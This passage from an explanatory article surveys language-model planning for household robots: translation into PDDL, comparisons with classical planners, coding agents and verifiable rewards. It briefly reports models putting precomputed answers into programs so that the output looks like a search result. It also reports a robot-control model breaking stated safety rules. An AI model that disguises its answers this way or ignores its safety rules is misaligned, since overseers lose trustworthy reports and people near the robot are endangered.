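The functions need no `hand-empty` fact, because Python can count what the robot is holding. But a program that searches with these functions can only run them, whereas Fast Downward can read the parts of a PDDL action and use them to build an easier version of the problem.

For each instruction, the model writes the facts that should hold at the end. The robot explores until it has seen every object in those facts, with the model suggesting where to look. A search then runs the functions on a record of the scene and always continues from the partial plan with the lowest score:

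score = steps so far + 3 × goal facts not yet true

In the soup problem, picking up the soup first scores 1 + 3 = 4. Opening the fridge scores 1 + 6 = 7, because it undoes the goal that the fridge be closed. The search therefore tries picking up the soup first, which leads only back to the start, and then opens the fridge.

In one of Xu and colleagues' tests of TESS in VirtualHome, the first step offered an average of about 176,000 possible actions. Keeping only those that involve the objects in the goal left 83, the precondition functions reduced these to 4, and a language model narrowed them to 2.

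The table shows the share of 1,000 VirtualHome tasks completed with models from the GPT-4.1 series. The systems in the last two rows received the full scene, so they did not need to explore.

| Method | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar objects | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESS | 85.1% | 71.4% | 74.7% |
| Reflexion, the best other method that had to explore | 59.0% | 36.0% | 64.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then a whole plan | 75.5% | 46.0% | 73.4% |
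| FLTRNN, which writes plans as code | 71.9% | 47.8% | 75.0% |

TESS had no advantage over FLTRNN on unfamiliar tasks, but FLTRNN had more information. The large gain on unfamiliar objects probably has little to do with the objects being new, because these methods received no training on the benchmark and, as Xu and colleagues explain, tasks in this group tend to involve more objects.

Most of the model's errors were in the action functions. Replacing its goals with the correct ones raised overall success from 80.0% to 82.0%. Also replacing its functions with the simulator's own rules raised success to 92.5%, and removing the limit on the search raised it to 100%. The functions failed in cases such as a robot trying to operate something else when both its hands were full, the same kind of omission as a missing `(hand-empty)`.

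TESS could not follow the fridge rule. Its prompt asks only for facts about the final state, and Xu and colleagues exclude instructions with constraints on timing or procedure. They considered temporal logic goals like those in *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for household agents, but found them ambiguous enough that models had trouble inferring them from the instructions. The model sometimes confused timing even in final-state goals. When an instruction told the robot to grab two objects and make sure they ended up in a container, the model also required the robot to be holding both at the end, so no plan could succeed.

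### One program for every problem of a kind

A model can also write a program that solves every problem in a domain, which removes the need to search for a plan each time. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) reports such Python programs for 17 PDDL domains. In 12 of them, the best programs solved every task that the domain's problem generator could produce.

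In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to do this without a PDDL domain, on tasks where geometry and physics also matter. A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run programs and revise its work. The study used Claude Code with Opus 5, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and with GPT-6 Astra.

Each agent received a description of the task and access to a simulator that it could reset and step forward, but not the simulator's source code. It had $20 of model usage to write a program. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on 100 new problems, with no language model involved. They repeated this five times for each of 28 simulated environments.

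Sixteen of the environments came with a task and motion planner for which people had written the predicates, actions, samplers and skills. The planners solved 47% of the problems there. GPT-6 Astra's programs solved 95%, Opus 5's 82% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 56%. In the environments where the researchers varied the number of objects, Astra's programs needed about half a second of computing per problem and the planners 29 seconds. These times don't include the time and money spent writing the programs or the work of building the planners.

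The agents experimented in the simulator. One Opus 5 run had no measurement of the robot's hand, so it moved a gripped cube around and used the cube's position to correct its model of the arm. This cut the average error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres. In an environment where a block was hard to reach, the success rate of a GPT-5.6 Sol program rose from 15% to 56% after a revision made the robot fetch another block from a distant table when the first attempt failed.

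Without a written goal, an agent can also learn the wrong rule. When sorting cubes into bins, Astra's programs chose each cube's bin by the cube's position in the list of objects. This worked with four cubes but failed on every problem with twenty. Given the source code, the agent could read which bin each cube belonged in, and success rose from 43% to 95%. Without the code, some tasks with many small objects remained nearly unsolved.

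Merler and colleagues assume full observation, meaning that the program receives the exact position and shape of every object at every step. Their results therefore do not show how well such programs would work if the robot misjudged the position of a fridge door or the soup was hidden behind the milk.

Some work has put coding agents on real robots. In *CaP-X*, models write control programs for handling objects. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*, none of the 12 leading models tested matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. Feedback from the run and repeated attempts narrowed the gap and closed it on several tasks. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes ENPIRE, in which agents reset a real scene, run a program, check the outcome and revise the program.

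### Specifications from video as a test and a reward

Code has to be tested in trial runs, and realistic simulation is slow. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses BDDL, the notation of the BEHAVIOR benchmark, to check plans in milliseconds. Its system can build a BDDL file from a video and a task description. It uses the description to determine which objects to look for, then takes the initial facts from selected video frames and the goal from the instruction. A language model then checks the draft file.

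In a test on 50 BEHAVIOR videos, the checking model accepted 37 drafts. GPT-5.4 judged that 36 at least partly agreed with the benchmark's own file on the main points. Some disagreements came from errors in the benchmark. One instruction was to put three Easter eggs next to a single tree, but the official goal put one of them next to a shrub.

To check a plan, a program applies its actions to the initial facts one by one. If an action breaks a precondition, the program records the error and carries on. The result also serves as a reward in reinforcement learning:

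reward = −0.5 + 2.5 × (share of goal facts true at the end), minus 1 if any action broke a precondition, plus 0.5 if every goal fact is true

For the original soup problem, the formula gives these rewards:

| Plan | Goal facts true | Broken precondition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four correct steps | 2 of 2 | No | 2.5 |
| Push the soup into the closed fridge | 2 of 2 | Yes | 1.5 |
| Put the soup in and leave the door open | 1 of 2 | No | 0.75 |
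| Do nothing | 1 of 2 | No | 0.75 |

A plan that does nothing scores the same as one that leaves the door open, because the fridge starts out closed. The formula also gives full marks to a plan that moves the cup while the fridge is open, because the goal covers only the final state.

Shi and colleagues used the checker to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They trained it first on a larger model's plans that had passed the check, then with the reward, and added a bonus for short answers once accuracy was stable. On 97 held-out tasks, each tried with one-armed and two-armed robots, the share of plans that reached the goal without an error rose from 77.3% to 97.3%. The best larger model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 93.8%. The bonus and related adjustments cut the average answer from 999 to 207 tokens without lowering accuracy.

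The test used the same kind of symbolic check as the training, so it doesn't show whether a robot could carry out the plans. The training tasks were 959 tasks from the benchmark and 1,158 variants that GPT-4o helped to write, not the tasks built from video. *Reinforced Embodied Planning with Verifiable Reward for Real-World Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes an earlier system that did turn video demonstrations into training data, pairing images with instructions and plans. It also used a reward that needed no simulator.

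## Whether a separate planner is still needed

Shi and colleagues' model wrote its own plans, and a formal file served only to check them. LLM+P and most of its successors divide the work differently: the model translates the task, and a planner finds the steps. The argument for this division has four premises:

1. Language models plan unreliably.
2. Planners plan reliably.
3. Translating a task is easier for a model than planning it.
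4. People and programs can check a written file before the robot moves.

LLM+P's scores in 2023 supported using a separate planner, because GPT-4 rarely found a correct plan on its own but usually wrote a usable problem file. Models have improved a lot since then, so the argument needs testing again.

### How badly models planned in 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues released a benchmark that became known as PlanBench. It describes a planning task in English, including each action's preconditions and effects, and asks a model for a plan, which a validator checks. Its Blocksworld tasks are small, with at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam and colleagues reported that GPT-4, the best model they tested, succeeded on only about 12% of tasks on average.

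The researchers also replaced the names in Blocksworld with unrelated words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. This makes no difference to a planner, but the models' success fell almost to zero. The researchers took the drop as evidence that the models were mostly recalling plans from their training data.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed a remedy in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The model suggests a plan, outside programs check it, and the model tries again using their error messages. Any plan that passes is correct by the checkers' standards, however poor the model's earlier suggestions were. In the kitchen, if a model suggested picking up the soup before opening the fridge, a validator would report that `(hand-empty)` is false at the second step, and the model could swap the two actions.

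The checkers need a formal description of the task, such as the two PDDL files, but they don't need a planner as long as the model eventually suggests a correct plan.

### Frontier models against competition planners

Models have since become much better at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, November 2025, updated May 2026) tested them on 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The tasks are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps.

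Each model received the PDDL domain and problem files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had to work out the whole plan without tools, and VAL then checked the plan. Three planners attempted the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is an older planner built on Fast Downward.

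The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings, a change that doesn't affect the planners, and repeated the test. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

| System | Original names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
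| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, but the results by domain don't show that the best model has overtaken planners on every kind of task.

| Domain | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | 31 | 44 | 40 |
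| Spanner | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Rovers | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Total | 253 | 245 | 231 |

Someone who chose the best planner for each domain would still have solved more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 253 to 245. Corrêa and colleagues found that models do especially well when a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners that each work only once, and tightens nuts at the end. A person quickly sees that the worker should pick up every spanner on the way. A heuristic that ignores deletions can miss this because it treats a single spanner as reusable.

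In its reasoning, the model often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport even with scrambled names. It identified Sokoban, for instance, from the grid with boxes to push. Memory of similar puzzles may therefore have helped in these four domains. But with scrambled names, the model solved a net seven fewer tasks in those domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so recognition probably doesn't explain most of its success.

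Any valid plan counted as a success, regardless of length. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks. A robot that tidied a kitchen this way might empty the fridge to add one can. Corrêa and colleagues note that planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan.

The models also need far greater computing resources. The planners ran on a single processor core and solved some tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and the researchers estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

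Most importantly for robots, the models received finished PDDL files, in which somebody had already chosen the predicates, written the actions and listed the initial facts. In the kitchen example, that would include deciding that `put` requires an open place and remembering to list `(is-open counter)` as an initial fact. The study therefore shows that a model can replace the planner's search on many tasks, but not that it can do without PDDL.

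*Plan-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark distinct from PlanBench, tests how well vision-language models plan in embodied scenes without PDDL files. On multi-step planning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.9. The benchmark differs in too many ways from tests that supply PDDL files for a direct comparison, but Gemini's low score suggests that planning well from complete files doesn't guarantee planning well from images.

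### A planner is only as right as its files

Planners don't always find a plan. The planner Scorpion Maidu failed to solve 126 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks. This matters less for the soup problem, which any planner solves almost instantly.

The files are a greater source of error for household robots. As Xu and colleagues point out, a search needs a complete initial state, a rule for what each action does and a way to recognise the goal. When a language model supplies these, the planner uses them as given, including any mistakes. Some of Musumeci and colleagues' valid plans failed in the simulator for this reason.

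A rough formula shows when translation is worthwhile. Let *t* be the share of tasks that a model translates correctly, *s* the share of correct files for which the planner finds a plan in time, and *d* the share of tasks that the model plans correctly by itself. Translation does better when

*t* × *s* > *d*

If *t* is 90% and *s* is 95%, the product is 85.5%. Translation is therefore the better choice for a model that plans correctly 12% of the time, but not for one that plans correctly 90% of the time. The formula slightly understates translation's success, because a planner can find a working plan from a file that contains a mistake. It also leaves out cost and the value of having a file to inspect.

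### Whether translating is easier than planning

In Huang and Zhang's 2025 Blocksworld tests, GPT-4o did better by translating problems into a planning language for a separate planner. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better by planning directly.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one-sentence constraints to Blocksworld and to a game about finding a coin in a house. One constraint was that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one immediately afterwards. The models included Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Direct planning again did better overall, with and without the constraints, although adding a constraint often halved the success of either method.

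Translation held up better than direct planning with 50 blocks, and scrambled names affected it much less. Adding a constraint largely removed this advantage. With both scrambled names and a constraint, translation's success rate fell by at least two-thirds.

PDDL3 has special syntax for constraints such as "keep the door shut while you work", but the models consistently did worse with it than with ordinary PDDL because they made more syntax errors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little PDDL3 in training.

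Results for scheduling are similar, although they don't involve PDDL. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on calendars, trips, meetings and logic puzzles. The models either answered directly or wrote a program, in ordinary Python or for the constraint solver Z3. Writing a program did worse than answering directly in 15 or 16 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset (the paper gives both counts).

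Translation also got much worse as problems grew, though in theory it should cope better with larger problems because a problem's description grows far more slowly than the number of possible answers. In 10 of 12 combinations, the models' Python programs succeeded less than half as often on the most constrained fifth of problems as on the least constrained fifth.

Most of the 80 failures that the researchers examined by hand came from constraints the model had written incorrectly, such as treating a start time as an end time. The solver can't detect these errors because the program still validly describes a different problem. A PDDL file that puts the soup in the cupboard when it is on the counter has the same kind of error.

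More recent evidence favours translation when the model can test and repair the files it writes. In Laule and colleagues' comparison, direct planning beat the earlier translation systems but lost to their agent PDDLCoder. Direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved even the largest. PDDLCoder used about 33,000 output tokens per problem, compared with 7,400 for direct planning, and reread far more text.

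Jiang and colleagues also found a large advantage for translation when they compared a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote problem files for Fast Downward, with larger models that planned directly.

| System | Logistics | Zenotravel | Blocksworld, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B with a planner | 78.0% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Claude 4.6 | 56.1% | 97.9% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% |
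| GLM-5 | 23.2% | 75.8% | 82.0% |

The researchers warn that the comparison isn't like-for-like. Their model had trained on similar problems from the first two domains. If they used their paper's general definition of planner success, they counted a translated file as a success whenever the planner found any plan, even if the file described the wrong problem. GPT-5.2's 6.2% is also surprisingly low, given that the earlier GPT-5 solved 12 of 45 much larger scrambled Blocksworld tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. Differences in prompts or in how long the models could reason may explain the gap.

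### Solving the problem while translating it

Translation is supposed to spare the model from having to search for a solution. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) checked whether it does by labelling the reasoning behind 2,000 translations. The models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B had translated scheduling problems, logic puzzles and Blocksworld problems into Python, Z3 or PDDL.

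In 85% of cases, the model's reasoning included work on the answer itself, such as trying out times for a meeting. This work took up 24% of all reasoning tokens and was usually wasted, because the finished program worked out the answer again. When the models wrote PDDL, only 51% of cases included such work, and it made up about 4% of the reasoning. That may be partly because the PDDL prompt supplied the correct problem file as a reference.

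About 9% of the programs that ran contained some or all of the answer from the model's reasoning. When that answer was wrong, all 19 programs that simply printed it failed, whereas 32% of the 84 programs that searched for an answer found a correct one. When the model's answer was right, testing the final output couldn't distinguish programs that printed the answer from programs that searched for it.

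In PDDL, a language model could make the same mistake by adding predicates that permit only the sequence of actions it had already chosen. Fast Downward would return that sequence, and the plan would look like the result of a search.

The most effective remedy was to hide the problem's details by replacing names, times and places with placeholders, which a program filled in only when it ran. This cut the tokens spent on solving by 97% without reducing accuracy, although it was tested only on two scheduling datasets with Python and Z3. In a kitchen robot, a program could similarly fill in the initial facts, as some systems already do, while the model writes only the goal.

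### What a check proves

If a validator accepts the four-step soup plan, it has proved that the soup will be in the fridge and the door will be shut after the fourth step, provided that the initial state in the file matches the kitchen, each skill has exactly the effects in the domain file, and nothing else changes the facts in the meantime. Even then, the plan does what Sam wanted only if the goal is right.

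| What can still be wrong | Kitchen example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Sam wanted the soup heated | Asking Sam |
| The initial state | The soup is in the cupboard | Looking before the first action |
| The rules | `put` doesn't mention that the shelf needs room | Trial runs |
| A skill | The can slips out of the gripper | Checking the effects of each action |
| Other events | Somebody shuts the fridge | Checking the preconditions of each action |

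Planetarium can catch the first two kinds of error only because it has a correct file to compare with.

Being able to check plans is a reason to have formal files, but less clearly a reason to use a separate planner. VAL can check a plan from GPT-5 as easily as one from Fast Downward, so a system could let the model plan, reject invalid plans and keep the same guarantee for every plan that passes.

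When a language model reports that a task is impossible, a validator has no plan to check, but a planner can still prove that no plan exists. A planner with an optimal search can also prove that no shorter plan exists, which a validator can't do.

A proof that no plan exists is also useful for checking rules. For example, to check that a robot can't hold soup and milk at once, someone could give a planner the goal `(and (holding soup) (holding milk))` in a kitchen with both items. If the planner proves the goal unreachable, no plan in that domain from that starting state can make the robot hold both. A validator would have to check each plan separately.

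### A simulator as a tool

A language model can also use the PDDL files to test actions while it plans. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) built a PDDL simulator that keeps track of the state while the model searches for a plan. The model can call the simulator to look up the current state, list the possible actions, take one, go back to the start, and submit a finished plan for checking.

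In the kitchen, a model that picked up the soup first would see that its only possible next action was to put the can back.

The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 102 Blocksworld problems with a limit of three minutes per problem. For comparison, the model also wrote complete plans without the simulator and started over whenever a plan was invalid.

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
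|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 85.3% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the simulator | 66.7% | 254,796 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writing whole plans | 63.7% | 44,705 |

With the simulator, the model solved only three more problems, at 5.7 times the cost per solution. Each method ran once on each problem, so the difference could be due to chance. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the feedback was too weak. A programmer's tests show whether the code works, but the simulator showed only the new state after each action, and the model had to judge whether it was getting closer to the goal. A planner's heuristic estimates the distance to the goal.

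With the simulator, the model also gave up on six problems that it wrongly or prematurely labeled unsolvable. It solved four of those six when it wrote whole plans instead. Fast Downward ran out of time on 15 problems, but it never returned an invalid plan or wrongly reported a problem as unsolvable.

The model's one apparent advantage was that, on the problems every method solved, its plans were mostly shorter than those of a Fast Downward configuration that keeps improving its first plan. The researchers think it may have been recalling familiar Blocksworld solutions, so the advantage may not carry over to a new domain.

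### Combining a planner with a model

A robot can also use a planner when the files cover the task and a language model when they don't. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, built such a system, called SCLPlan. An engineer writes the PDDL domain, and a language model translates the instruction into a goal. The system then works as follows:

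1. Before each action, a planner looks for a complete plan from what the robot currently knows.
2. If it finds one, the robot follows it.
3. If it doesn't, the language model suggests the next action.
4. A program checks that action's preconditions and, if any are false, tries to find actions that will make them true.

Suppose the robot hasn't found the soup yet. The planner has no complete plan, so the language model suggests looking in the cupboard. If the cupboard is shut, the program adds an action to open it. Once the robot sees the soup, the planner can take over.

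Byrd and colleagues tested the system on the 134 ALFWorld tasks, on 16 harder household tasks in another simulator, and on 10 tasks with a real Spot robot. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld, GPT-4o mini | ALFWorld, GPT-4o | Harder tasks, GPT-4o mini | Harder tasks, GPT-4o | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 35.1 | 61.9 | 6.2 | 31.2 | 50 |
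| Model with precondition checks | 81.3 | 97.0 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 70 |
| Planner alone | – | – | – | – | 30 |
| Full system | 99.3 | 98.5 | 62.5 | 93.8 | 100 |

In ALFWorld, the planner chose about four-fifths of the full system's actions. On the harder tasks, the planner almost never found a complete plan, and most of the improvement came from checking the model's suggestions. One such task was to rinse a pan with no "clean" action available, so the robot had to work out that it could put the pan in the sink and turn on the tap.

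The precondition checks probably matter more for older or weaker models. GPT-5.1 later did about as well on ALFWorld without a planner. The real-robot results are also uncertain because they cover only ten tasks. On three of them, the model succeeded alone but failed with the precondition checks, which suggests that chance had a large effect.

### Models that choose robot skills directly

Some robots now run without a planner or a PDDL domain. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), Lima, Vinci and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, to choose a robot's skills one at a time. The model could query a list of currently known facts, such as which objects were on which table, and received a report after each action. A long prompt in plain English described the robot, its skills and the rules it had to follow.

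The researchers tried the system on Mobipick, a wheeled indoor robot with an arm, and on a simulated farm robot. Adapting it to the second robot took about a day, mostly spent changing the prompt and connecting the new skills. Writing and debugging a PDDL domain might well have taken longer.

One task shows that the model could plan ahead. The robot had to carry a box from one table to another, but it was not allowed to put anything on a table it hadn't looked at. It couldn't look while holding the box, because moving the arm into position would have tipped out the contents. The model had it look at the second table first and then fetch the box.

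Other tasks went less well:

- When asked for any tool that could drive a screw, the model chose a screwdriver, although the prompt warned that it was harder to grasp than the power drill. The arm was about to hit the table when a person pressed the emergency stop.
- The robot sometimes put an object down without checking that there was room.
- During a long tidying task, it put a box on a table using an old view of what was there.
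- After correctly refusing to do a somersault, the model offered other movements that the robot couldn't do either.

Lima and colleagues had to repeat important safety rules in several parts of the prompt, and the model still broke them occasionally. They describe demonstrations but report no success rates or comparison with a planner, so the study doesn't show how often the model breaks the rules. Newer models may follow them more reliably.

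A PDDL precondition could prevent some of these failures. Suppose `put` required a fact such as `(recently-seen table2)`, and the domain made that fact false whenever the robot left the table. A program that checked preconditions outside the model would then block the robot from putting the box down until it had looked at the table again, even if the model overlooked the rule. This check would not have kept the arm from hitting the table, since every symbolic precondition for picking up the screwdriver could have been true. Preventing that collision would have required a motion planner to check the arm's path.
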